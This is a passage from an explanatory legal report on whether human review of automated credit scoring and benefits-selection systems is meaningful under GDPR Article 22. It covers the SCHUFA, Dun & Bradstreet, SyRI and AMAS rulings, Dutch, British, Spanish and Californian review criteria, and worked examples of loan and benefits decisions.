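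Nicolas presented the ruling as a win for the data collectors, while Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, stressed the lighter burden of proof and noted that outsiders could hardly ever show how much weight a company gave to a score. For rejected applicants, the presumption will probably matter more than the loss in court. SCHUFA could try to rebut it with evidence that a bank employee assessed the application, but the bank holds that evidence. The bank may be reluctant to help, because insisting that its own officer decided independently means taking responsibility for the refusal.

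OQ's case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which ruled on 19 November 2025, seven years after her complaint. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found SCHUFA had violated her right of access by not explaining the factors and weights behind her score of 85.96 per cent. The court ordered the data protection authority to enforce proper disclosure.

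The CJEU had also left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The only candidate was Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which requires the data behind a score to be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and forbids scores based on addresses alone. However, it regulates the use of scores, not their calculation, and it gives consumers no right to human intervention, one of the safeguards the CJEU said an authorising law must contain. The German government proposed a replacement in February 2024, but parliament didn't pass it before the 2025 election. In June 2026, ad-hocnews (2026) reported that a new legal framework for scoring was expected as early as November.

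The EU's Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing. They can ask the lender for an explanation, put their point of view and request a review of the decision. Because the directive omits the word "solely", a lender cannot avoid this review by adding a nominal reviewer. The borrower still has to request the review, and it comes after the refusal. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) sets out the legal affairs committee's recommendations on the German implementing bill.

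SCHUFA introduced a new scoring method on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Nicolas describes the new score as using twelve stated criteria, which may make it easier for consumers to check. This transparency doesn't affect whether a bank draws strongly on the score, and a loan officer can rubber-stamp it just as easily as before.

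### What the bureau must explain

If the score is a decision, the person it concerns can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The bureau told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

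The information CK received seemed to contradict the profiling, because it showed her as having very good credit standing when the profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert in Vienna concluded that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the bureau to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

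The CJEU recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and what result it produced for the person. The bureau must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy this duty, because most people could not use either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data about them would have changed the result. CK, for example, might be told that a longer period at her current address would have moved her above the operator's threshold.

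The court tied this right to the Article 22 rights to express a view on an automated decision and contest it, which are of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons. It also did not give trade secrets automatic priority. According to MLex, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must turn to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

An explanation of this kind would also help a loan officer. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU noted that banks generally lack the information needed to explain a bureau's score. The officer can accept or ignore the score, but cannot find out, for example, that it was lowered because of a recent move the applicant made to be nearer to a new job. But the right to an explanation belongs to the applicant, who usually exercises it only after a refusal.

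### Traffic lights in German banks

The court judgments contain little about what bank employees do with a score. Züger and colleagues studied this for German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They began with desk research, then held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups. They then conducted 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and representatives of SCHUFA and of BaFin, the German financial regulator. The researchers used this material to build a model of the people and systems involved in a loan.

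In the process they describe, the bank's system combines an internal rating, based on factors such as income and account history, with an external score, usually from SCHUFA, and then shows a coloured light. Green means that front-office staff should generally approve the loan, and red means that they should reject it. Yellow means that the system has no clear recommendation, so the loan officer passes the application to a risk analyst, who considers additional criteria and decides largely independently of the system. According to the interviewees, the system uses fixed rules set by management and no machine learning. Some of the staff who worked with it every day still called it AI, which suggests that they did not fully understand the system they were supervising.

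Staff can also go against the light or bypass the system. One interviewee recalled an employee processing a home loan for parents on parental leave entirely by hand. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system registered him as having no income. In both cases the application form had no suitable place for the most important fact, but an employee who understood it could take it into account.

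Züger and colleagues compare these tasks with a list of nine roles for people in automated processes, drawn up by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues. They propose adding a *special case handling role*, in which a person recognises that the system can't deal with a case and handles it differently. They would also extend the existing *resilience role*, in which people take over when a system fails, to yellow cases. In these cases, the system is working properly but refers the decision to a person because its result is uncertain.

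Human discretion did not always help the applicant. An adviser said colleagues in the credit department had turned down a sound customer because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. Bonuses and fear of blame can also affect how willing employees are to depart from a recommendation.

The study gives good evidence that people make real decisions on some applications at German banks. It cannot show how many, because the researchers relied on what experts told them and did not examine case files. One credit risk expert insisted that "people make the decisions", and gave the example of an analyst who approves a loan despite a poor rating. That may be accurate for analysts, though bank employees have some reason to emphasise their own judgment. The example doesn't establish how often a front-desk officer questions a red light. Records of individual cases, or experiments on lending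 decisions, would be better evidence of that.

### One hundred applications

Suppose a bank with such a system receives 100 applications and the system marks 70 green, 10 yellow and 20 red. Loan officers confirm all the green lights. Analysts read the yellow files, then approve six and refuse four. Officers notice that two of the red applications involve unusual incomes and send them for assessment by hand, which leads to one approval and one refusal. They see only the light for the other 18 and confirm the refusals.

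| Route | Applications | What the employee does | Approved | Refused | Meaningful human involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 70 | Confirms the light | 70 | 0 | No |
| Yellow | 10 | Reads the file, considers further criteria and decides | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Red, confirmed | 18 | Confirms the light | 0 | 18 | No |
| Red, assessed by hand | 2 | Examines the unusual income and decides | 1 | 1 | Yes |

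The bank refuses 23 people, but an employee has assessed only five of their applications. The other 18 refusals, on the red route, are solely automated. Careful review of the yellow files does not change that, because those files belong to other applicants.

An average review time can hide this. If the yellow cases and the two cases assessed by hand take 40 minutes each and the other 88 take one minute each, the bank spends 568 minutes on 100 applications. It could report an average of nearly six minutes per application, although no employee spent more than one minute on any of the 18.

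The bank might reply that its officers were free to send any red application for assessment by hand, as they did with two of the 20. A regulator needs to know how those two came to the officers' attention. If the officers opened all 20 files and looked for circumstances that the form could not record, the 18 refusals might also be human decisions. The bank's reply is weak if the two applicants were assessed by hand because they visited a branch and explained themselves, while the rest applied online.

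The 70 approvals are automated too, and Article 22 may cover them because a loan contract has legal effects. Few of these applicants will complain, but some might have a grievance if the system also set their interest rate.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, it also matters whose system made each refusal. Suppose 12 of the 18 applicants got a red light because their SCHUFA score was below the bank's cut-off, and six because their income was too low under the bank's own rules. The bank drew strongly on the score for the 12, so SCHUFA made a decision about them, and they can demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The score made no difference to the other six, so they need to ask the bank.

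The case of the four applicants whom the analysts refused is less clear. SCHUFA sent the bank their scores shortly before the refusals, so the Federal Court would presume that the scores were decisive for them too. An analyst's notes on the additional criteria could rebut the presumption. Without such notes, a court could not tell a thorough review from a quick glance at the score.

### Reasons for refusal in American law

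American credit law has no general counterpart to Article 22, and a lender may refuse loans by automated means alone. If the process is only partly automated, however, the lender must work out which part led to a refusal. This requirement is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and in its official commentary, both as in force in 2025.

Regulation B distinguishes credit scoring systems from judgmental systems. A credit scoring system must evaluate applicants mechanically and meet statistical standards, including periodic revalidation. A *judgmental system* is any other way of evaluating creditworthiness, even if nobody exercises judgment, so the label is not evidence of human control. The German banks' traffic lights, for example, might count as judgmental if they were based only on management's rules. The distinction matters mainly for how a lender may consider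 an applicant's age.

The rules on reasons are more useful for the 100 applications. A lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and may not simply tell applicants that they missed the qualifying score. If the refusal was based on a scoring system, the reasons must come from the factors the system scored. Under a judgmental system, they must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the person making the decision *actually reviewed*.

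When a lender combines credit scoring with an employee's assessment, the commentary requires the reasons for a refusal to come from the component that the applicant failed. An application that is neither approved nor rejected on its score falls into a "gray band", much like a yellow light. If an employee then assesses and refuses it, the reasons must come from both components. Assuming that the bank's system met the standards for credit scoring, the 18 applicants with confirmed red lights would get reasons drawn from the scored factors, while the four whom the analysts refused would get reasons from both the score and the analysts' assessment.

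A lender that follows these rules has to trace each refusal to the process that produced it, and cannot cite the analysts' work to explain the red refusals. If it claimed that an officer had judged each red application individually, it would have to name the factors the officer reviewed, and an officer who saw only a red light reviewed none. But the rules require only an accurate notice. A lender can automate every refusal and still comply, and the commentary doesn't require it to explain how a factor counted against an applicant. It may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the period was too short.

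## Selecting, profiling and deciding in European benefits systems

In consumer lending, the score and the refusal usually come close together, and both concern whether to lend. Benefits agencies often use automated systems earlier and for a different purpose. A system might pick out claims for an employee to check, or sort unemployed people into groups that receive different kinds of help, and a caseworker acts on the result days or months later. When the caseworker reduces a payment, the reason may lie entirely in the claimant's bank statements, which someone checked because of the score.

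The test of the caseworker's role therefore depends on when selection begins to affect the claimant. A caseworker who assesses the file before anything changes can still prevent any harm, but if the selection itself stops a payment, the claimant has already gone without money by the time the caseworker opens the file.

### The Dutch advice on automated selection

Dutch authorities use automated rules to select tax returns and applications for allowances for manual checks. In March 2024, the lawyer who advises the Dutch state thought it likely that such selection could affect people seriously enough to fall under Article 22, although there was too little case law to be certain. Three state secretaries later described this opinion in the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2024), a letter to the lower house of parliament. If the lawyer was right, public bodies might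 have been selecting cases this way without the required legal basis. The government asked the data protection regulator for further advice.

The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, responded on 10 October with the more permissive *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). A public body may select cases automatically without a specific law if the person faces consequences only after meaningful human involvement. The body does need such a law if the computer alone determines whether there are consequences.

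The regulator interprets "profiling" broadly, and whether a selection rule counts depends on its purpose. Selecting claims above a certain amount is profiling if the reason is that large claims tend to carry certain risks, but not if the reason is that a different statutory rate applies to them, because the rule then only applies the law to an established fact. A system that marks 1% of applications as high risk also profiles the other 99% as low risk.

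"Decision" is just as broad in this reading and covers any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual, including sending a file for a manual check. Almost everything then depends on how serious the effect is. The regulator considers whether that *kind* of decision could significantly affect people, not what happened in a particular case. This partly answers Binns and Veale, who had asked whether possible effects count or only actual ones. An agency can assess a selection rule's potential effects before using it, though it still has to decide how serious and how likely they are.

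The advice applies this to income tax. Suppose a rule flags returns from first-time homeowners because these often contain mistakes. The system sends those returns to an employee and issues an automatic assessment for returns that no rule has flagged. The automatic assessments are solely automated decisions with legal effect, but the regulator considers them separate from the profiling because they simply follow the figures supplied by the taxpayer, their bank or their employer.

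This separation matters because the Dutch act implementing the GDPR lets public bodies automate decisions only if they are not based on profiling. The separation works well for tax returns, since the assessment matches what the taxpayer declared. It might not help the hypothetical agency that calculated yearly income by multiplying one month's pay by twelve, because the agency was arguably predicting the claimant's economic situation, and it based the refusal directly on that prediction.

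When a rule flags a return, the employee must at least check whether the assumption behind the rule holds for that taxpayer. If the rule assumes that first-time homeowners often make mistakes, the employee must check whether this one did. After this check, the final assessment rests on the facts the employee found and falls outside Article 22.

The regulator also expects automated systems to protect citizens from harmful mistakes. An agency should send a case to a person if it may hold relevant information that its system cannot take into account. In the housing-benefit example, the payslips explaining the back pay would count as such information if the agency already had them. The agency should also send a case to a person when it involves a surprising or relatively large demand for money that might force someone into steps they cannot reverse.

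### The five conditions

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens allows automated risk selection without a specific law under five conditions:

1. The agency has investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
2. It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs all the same.
3. The consequences of selection for the person follow only after meaningful human involvement.
4. Selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
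5. The person can find out about the selection.

The third condition requires the official handling the case to know how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision. This is more knowledge of the system than the Article 29 Working Party's general call for authority and competence requires. Officials need it to check the system's assumptions. For example, a caseworker who knows that the system flagged a file because two adults share an address can ask whether one of them is a lodger. If the caseworker sees only the words "high risk", they don't know which assumption to check and may go through the file until something looks wrong.

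In the regulator's example, a computer in effect decides that a claimant will get a home visit, and the official does not know precisely how the rule works. Even though an official makes the visit, this is a solely automated decision based on profiling, and it is unlawful without a specific legal basis.

The regulator says that an agency may not use a selection rule whose criteria nobody can properly test, such as the weights in a neural network, because the person selected might then be unable to show a court that the rule discriminates. Agencies must also tell people why they were selected, no later than when they announce the final decision. A more general explanation may be enough if full details would undermine fraud detection.

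The fourth condition covers effects that no caseworker has considered. Having to supply more information is not normally a significant effect, and neither is an ordinary, foreseeable check or a greater chance that the agency will discover an error. But the effect can be significant if the agency shares the flag with other authorities, or if one selection leads to repeated intrusive investigations.

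Suppose a system flags the file of someone who receives housing benefit. The advice would lead to different answers depending on what happens next:

| What follows the flag | When the effect begins | Specific law needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker who knows the reason for the flag asks for two payslips, and payments continue | After the caseworker's assessment | No, if the other conditions hold |
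| The system stops the payment until somebody has checked the file | At the flag | Yes |
| The system orders an unannounced home visit, which a caseworker carries out | At the order | Yes |
| The system sends the flag to other authorities, which may act on it | When they receive it | Yes |
| The flag stays on file and triggers a full check every year | As the checks accumulate | Probably, unless the agency changes the rule |

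The caseworker may be equally diligent in all five situations. In the second, for example, they might read every document and restore the payment within a week. The claimant would still have lost a week's money because of a decision that no person took part in.

### What the government made of the advice

The state secretaries concluded in December 2024 that the selection tools described in the advice had a legal basis. Members of parliament had asked for a list of government algorithms that might be illegal and a list of finance ministry algorithms that might conflict with the SCHUFA judgment. The government decided against a separate inventory. It argued that the regulator considered the models to be outside the prohibition, and that an inventory would take time from employees who were already entering algorithms in a public register.

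That argument is incomplete, because the advice exempts a selection system only if the person who acts on its results is meaningfully involved, and the regulator said it had not investigated what happens in practice. An inventory could have helped establish which systems met that condition. The state secretaries did accept that each process needs its own assessment, and promised to examine some selection tools.

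A member of parliament asked whether the regulator had been more lenient than the EU's Court of Justice. In March 2025 the state secretary for justice said it had not (Tweede Kamer, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2025). He accepted that a decision made by a person can still count as automated if it depends mainly on a score. In his view, the regulator had applied the same principle by insisting that human involvement be meaningful.

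There is a good argument for treating selection scores differently from SCHUFA's credit scores. A credit score counts for or against the loan itself, whereas a selection score determines only whose file a caseworker reads, and the facts in the file should determine the outcome. But the argument holds only while the caseworker treats the flag as a reason to check the file. If they treat it as evidence against the claimant, and reject an explanation they would have accepted from an unflagged claimant, the score is influencing the outcome too.

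In July 2025, two Dutch state secretaries wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025) that, as far as they knew, public bodies let consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement. But in the same answers, they wrote that nobody had yet definitively settled what makes human involvement meaningful. They also agreed that without clear documentation it is practically impossible to establish whether a decision rests solely on profiling.

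### Whether selection is itself a harm

The regulator's position assumes that an ordinary check does little harm. A person who has to repay money after a correct and properly reasoned decision has no grounds to complain about being selected for a check, because the law would require anyone in that situation to repay. This argument is persuasive when applied to a single claimant.

The argument is less persuasive for groups. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom have made an honest mistake in their own favour. A selection rule sends half of the files from the first district to caseworkers, but only one in twenty from the second. If the rule picks at random within each district, the caseworkers will find about 50 mistakes in the first and 5 in the second. They will also have questioned about 450 people in the first district who had made no mistake, compared with about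 45 in the second.

Even if every demand for repayment were correct and every caseworker thorough, a claimant in the first district would be ten times as likely to have to repay money for the same mistake. The caseworkers cannot correct this because they never see the files that the system did not select. Meaningful human involvement in each selected case therefore does not protect claimants against an unfair selection rule.

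The regulator's first two conditions address this problem by requiring the agency to examine the rule as a whole. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also accepts that exposing certain groups to a substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations year after year can be a significant effect in itself, if it is serious enough. This brings the regulator's position closer to that of the state's lawyer, but their starting points still differ because the regulator assumes that ordinary selection is harmless unless something aggravates it.

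In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the algorithm's selection of families and the later human decisions both failed. According to Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, a self-learning algorithm disproportionately flagged low-income and ethnic minority families as fraud risks. Authorities wrongly investigated families and made them repay debts they did not owe, which pushed thousands of people into poverty.

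Fatma Çapkurt raised a different objection in the law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* in April 2025. In questions to the government, a member of parliament said Çapkurt found the five conditions hard to understand in light of Article 22, because they do not determine whether a decision rests solely on profiling. According to the state secretaries' summary, she also argued that the regulator had overlooked the right to respect for private life.

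The state secretaries found the first point understandable, but replied that the regulator had meant the conditions to apply to selection that falls outside the prohibition. This explains the list but leaves the legal source of some conditions unclear. On the second point, they agreed that the state may interfere with private life only under a clear and foreseeable law. They considered that the law assigning a public body its task also provides the basis for processing the data that body needs.

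### SyRI and the risk report

A Dutch court considered whether an official suspicion can harm someone before any authority acts on it. The case concerned SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a system that linked files from different public bodies to detect benefit and tax fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes the process. The participating bodies first agreed on a risk model with the social affairs ministry and sent their data to the Information Bureau, which replaced names with codes and compared the files with the model's indicators. The bureau then restored the identities in the suspicious cases and sent those cases to the ministry, which examined them further.

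The government kept the risk model secret but gave examples of possible indicators. One was two people appearing to live together despite having reported different addresses, which can entitle them to more money. Another was a person having several garages and having owned several vehicles, which might point to hidden assets. The end product was a *risk report*, a notice to the participating bodies that a person was worth investigating.

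A group of civil society organisations and a trade union federation took the state to court, arguing that submitting a risk report was itself a solely automated decision. They said that neither the removal of false positives beforehand nor the assessment by the authorities that received the report was meaningful human involvement. The state denied this, saying that at least one of the bodies would have to examine any discrepancy before taking a decision with legal consequences.

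The Hague District Court (2020) found that a risk report had no legal effect but had a similarly significant effect on the person's private life. The state could store the report for two years, and the participating bodies could use it for up to 20 months. The police and the public prosecutor could also learn of it on request. The legislation did not require anyone to tell the person that the report existed. The court reached this finding even though a report did not always lead to an investigation and an authority could not impose a sanction based on the report alone.

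The court then declined to say whether SyRI met the GDPR's definition of automated decision-making or fell within an exception. It did not need to decide this because it was reviewing the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It held that the legislation violated Article 8, in part because it was too opaque for anyone to verify that the interference with private life was necessary and proportionate. In assessing how serious the interference was, the court took into account the significant effect of the risk reports.

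Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the judgment important but limited to the circumstances of the case. It supports the view that an effect can begin before any caseworker contacts the person, and that a later investigation does not undo that effect. It does not establish whether the ministry's examination of the suspicious cases was meaningful human involvement.

The judgment also fits the regulator's fourth condition better than a general claim that selection is harmful, because the court relied on the storage and further use of the report. A flag that sends a tax return to an employee and is deleted once the employee has read it would involve neither, but a benefits agency that keeps every flag for two years in case it becomes useful would be much closer to SyRI.

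### Austrian job seekers and their counsellors

A caseworker should look for facts after a system flags a claim, but when a system sorts people into groups that receive different services, assignment to a group is already part of the outcome. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing such a sorting system, the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), in 2016. Courts and the data protection authority disagreed for five years about whether the AMS's counsellors or the system would make the decision.

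AMAS estimated how likely a job seeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used data such as age group, sex, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, career history and the regional job market. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the medium group received intensive support from the full range of services. Those in the low group could get 90 to 95 per cent of the measures, but not expensive specialised training.

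Counsellors could add much that the AMAS calculation left out. It did not include motivation, addiction, debts or housing, and it recorded education at only three levels. In its guidelines, the AMS told counsellors to discuss the result with the job seeker and document any disagreement. The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for counsellors from January 2021.

The four rulings on AMAS treated the counsellor's freedom to depart from the score in different ways:

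| Ruling | The counsellor's freedom to depart from the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority, August 2020 | It rests on internal guidelines that are not binding, and some counsellors may rely on the score alone | Ban from January 2021 unless the AMS has a suitable legal basis |
| Federal Administrative Court, December 2020 | Binding guidelines and training leave the final decision to counsellors | Ban annulled |
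| Supreme Administrative Court, December 2023 | Having the final decision is not enough, because the score may still be decisive | Case sent back for new findings |
| Federal Administrative Court, September 2025 | Counsellors may depart from the score, and sometimes must, and nothing indicates that they treat it as decisive | Ban annulled |

The authority and the first court disagreed about the guidelines and, more importantly, about rubber-stamping. The authority argued that counsellors with less time for each interview might routinely adopt the calculated value. The court replied that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention, and that whether the AMS stopped its employees from misusing the system did not affect whether the processing itself was lawful.

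That reasoning would leave the article with little effect. An organisation could write guidelines that require independent judgment, give its employees no time to exercise it, and treat their predictable failure to do so as individual misconduct. The Working Party's guidelines support the opposite view, since they focus on whether the person actually influences the result.

The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) overturned the ruling two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating the value can itself be an automated decision if the value is decisive for the group in which a job seeker is placed. This could be true even though counsellors had the last word, because the lender also had the last word in SCHUFA's case. A separation between the calculation and the decision might be purely formal.

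The Austrian court's ruling extended the SCHUFA judgment, which closed a gap in protection between a credit bureau and a lender. The court applied the same test to the AMS, even though the AMS both calculated the value and used it, so a job seeker would have known whom to ask. On this approach, a benefits agency or bank that calculates its own scores could be making an automated decision when it calculates them, even if an employee later confirms the result.

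The court also distinguished between a score that is the only basis for a decision and one that is decisive. Guidelines and training might show that counsellors did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but they did not rule out that the score usually determined the outcome. The lower court therefore had to find out which other factors counsellors took into account and to what extent, which goes further than asking whether they were allowed to disagree with the score.

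The authority lost its argument that the AMS needed a law expressly mentioning profiling. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof found the statutory description of the AMS's tasks clear enough to justify processing the data, including the health data. But the employment service act did not authorise solely automated decisions under Article 22. The weight of the score was therefore crucial, because the AMS had no obvious fallback if the score proved decisive.

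### The ruling of September 2025

The Federal Administrative Court again decided in favour of the AMS on 1 September 2025. PPC Land quotes the court's finding that a personal interview always preceded the counsellor's assessment. Counsellors were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value in individual cases. They could read an explanation of the classification, and each regional office had an employee who checked the result's plausibility when a counsellor doubted it. Once a counsellor had corrected a value, the system could not overwrite the correction.

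AMAS might place a job seeker in the low group because she has been out of work for two years. She might then tell her counsellor that she had been looking after her father, who has since died, and that she has just finished an advanced course that the three-level education scale cannot show. A counsellor who follows the AMS's rules would move her to a higher group, and the correction would last. The loan officer who sees only a red light could not make a similar correction, because the officer has no information that the system lacks.

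The interview is the best evidence in the ruling because it gives the counsellor independent information about the person. Most of the other findings concern what counsellors could do and were supposed to do. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without using their discretion. The court replied that, given the guidelines and controls, there were "no indications" that counsellors would use AMAS as the decisive factor.

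An absence of signs of rubber-stamping is weak evidence unless somebody has looked for them. The AMS monitored how often counsellors changed the calculated values so that it could intervene if they simply accepted them. A court could use such records to calculate the override rate, the share of cases in which counsellors departed from the system. PPC Land's account of the ruling does not report this rate. A low rate would not have proved that counsellors were rubber-stamping, but the court could have weighed it against the guidelines.

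Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) never began its planned compulsory use of the AMAS algorithm, so the court was partly judging how counsellors would have behaved. It may now be too late to find out. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all its AMAS data after the ban, and that the project has ended despite the victory in court. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not allow a further ordinary appeal, although the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

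The last two rulings are most useful to other agencies when read together. The 2023 judgment explains why a formal power to disagree is not enough, and the 2025 ruling lists arrangements that can persuade a court that the power is real. An agency that copied the training and the guidelines but left out the interview would have adopted only the easier arrangements.

### A British tool that suggests a match

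In the Austrian system, a counsellor who accepted a wrong score could still give the job seeker most kinds of support. A wrong suggestion can matter more when the system contributes directly to deciding whether to pay a benefit. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses such a system, the Online Medical Matching Tool, for employment and support allowance. The tool offers a "matching profile" for a claim, and a department employee, called an agent, then reviews the case and decides whether to award the benefit.

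According to Computer Weekly, the department acknowledges in its own risk assessment that the tool could make the agent's decision less meaningful if agents simply accept the suggestion. An agent might do so out of automation bias, or just to get through the day's cases.

The warning is not evidence that agents behave this way. The department's statement that an agent "performs a case review" doesn't settle the question either, because it leaves open what the agent reads. One agent could study the claimant's medical evidence, reach a view and then compare it with the profile. Another could read the profile first and then check the evidence for anything that plainly contradicts it. Both would have reviewed the case, but the first would be much better placed to notice that the tool had matched the claimant to the wrong condition.

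The public knows about tools like this partly because central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithms since February 2024. In early 2025, Computer Weekly counted only 47 records, more than half of them published since the start of that year. A claimant can learn from such a record that a tool exists and that a person is supposed to make the decision, but not whether an agent assessed their own claim.

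The difference has legal consequences for the department because a tool that matches medical information presumably uses health data, and British law still restricts solely automated decisions based on such data. The ICO's draft guidance tests each decision separately, so those restrictions would cover a claim for which the agent opened only the profile, even if another agent read every medical report on other claims.

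## Whether the reviewer has the power and means to decide

A department may truthfully say that a reviewer checks every claim, but the reviewer might have had no real chance to reach a different result. Regulators have therefore divided meaningful human involvement into conditions they can check. The reviewer must be competent, have the authority to change the outcome, have access to information beyond the system's inputs, have enough time, be able to disagree without being penalised, and be able to act before the decision takes effect. An organisation can promise these conditions in a policy without providing them, so a regulator also needs evidence of how reviewers work in practice.

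### Four sets of criteria

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on its tool in March 2025 and published the final version that July. The draft consists largely of questions for people designing a review process, and the regulator warns that it is not a checklist. According to Digital Policy Alert, the regulator still calls in the final version for reviewers to have manageable workloads and real authority, and to consider factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

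Under the ICO's draft of 31 March 2026, which interprets the new British statute, a reviewer should assess the decision at an appropriate point, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system, and consider the relevant data. The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person.

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a post by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), covers the reviewer's competence, training, independence and means. The AEPD uses "competence" to mean the authority to alter the outcome, whereas the Dutch regulator uses it to mean knowledge and skill.

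California defines human involvement in a regulation that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. According to JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a business uses the output without such involvement, the technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making, as Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. When the decision is significant, the business must then give people notice, access to information and a way to opt out. The rules apply to businesses, so they do not cover a public benefits agency.

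| Condition | Netherlands (draft) | UK (draft) | Spain | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can overrule the output, and does so when necessary | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority or an assigned task that allows a change | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Competence | Can make the decision and broadly understands the algorithm; a team may share these skills | Training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Ability to evaluate both the decision and the system | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
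| Information | All relevant factors, including ones the algorithm leaves out | Relevant data and factors on which the decision was based | Whatever shaped the output, plus other data the reviewer considers necessary | The output and any other relevant information |
| Time | Enough for the kind of decision, with no fixed minimum | Not listed separately | Enough for each decision | Not listed separately |
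| Freedom from penalty | No punishment for challenging the algorithm | Not listed separately | No pressure from inside or outside the organisation | Not listed separately |
| Timing | Before the final decision | Before the organisation applies the decision | Before the organisation applies the decision | Not listed separately |

The lists differ in legal force. California's definition is binding, the Dutch and Spanish texts are advisory, and the ICO describes its British list as non-exhaustive. Several respondents to the Dutch consultation asked the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens to clarify the legal status of its tool.

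### Authority to change the outcome

A reviewer has authority if they can change the result and the organisation acts on the change. The AEPD gives the example of someone without this authority, a prison officer who carries out a judge's parole decision that draws on an algorithm's prediction that the inmate will reoffend. The officer handles the case but cannot change the prediction or the decision.

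The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a question on whether the reviewer's task description explicitly mentions the power to override the system. This is worth checking, but a bank can easily add such a line, and the reviewer may still lack the means to override the system. In an example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a manager sees at once that the system has linked an automatic warning about an underperforming employee to the wrong person, but the warning stands because the manager has never received instructions for making changes in the system.

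A regulator could get more convincing evidence by asking a loan officer to reverse a refusal on a dummy application, then checking whether the bank's system produces an offer. If the officer first needs a supervisor's approval, the regulator needs to look at how the supervisor handles these requests, because the supervisor may hold the power to decide.

A caseworker who discovers that the system has miscalculated income in ten files can correct those ten, but colleagues may be approving the same error in hundreds of others. The EDPS therefore also asks whether reviewers can halt the entire system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systemic fault.

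### Competence

A reviewer has to understand both the subject and the system. For an automated medical diagnosis, the AEPD would require a health professional in the relevant specialty, because nobody else would know enough to dispute the result. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that a reviewer who doesn't know roughly how the algorithm reaches its results would have to repeat the whole process to judge them.

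Judging a system's output can be harder than making the decision unaided, and one employee may not have all the necessary skills. The Dutch draft allows a team to share the work, for instance by pairing a benefits specialist with a colleague who understands the algorithm. The British draft refers to "a human" who meets all the criteria, and it does not mention teams. A British agency that divides the work this way should at least ensure that the person who signs can consult the colleague about the case.

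Organisations usually offer training certificates as proof that reviewers have the means to decide. These show that employees attended a course, but the course may have presented the algorithm as infallible or described an older version of it. The EDPS advises institutions to re-evaluate their oversight procedures whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. For example, a loan officer trained to interpret SCHUFA's old score would have needed new training when the credit bureau changed its method in March 2026.

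Some of the Dutch regulator's training questions would also work well in an interview with a reviewer, such as which inputs matter most, what happens to the output if one of them changes, and how often the system is wrong. The draft also asks whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm, and the EDPS recommends testing this periodically. A caseworker who can't work out a simple entitlement by hand is unlikely to notice when the system gets one wrong.

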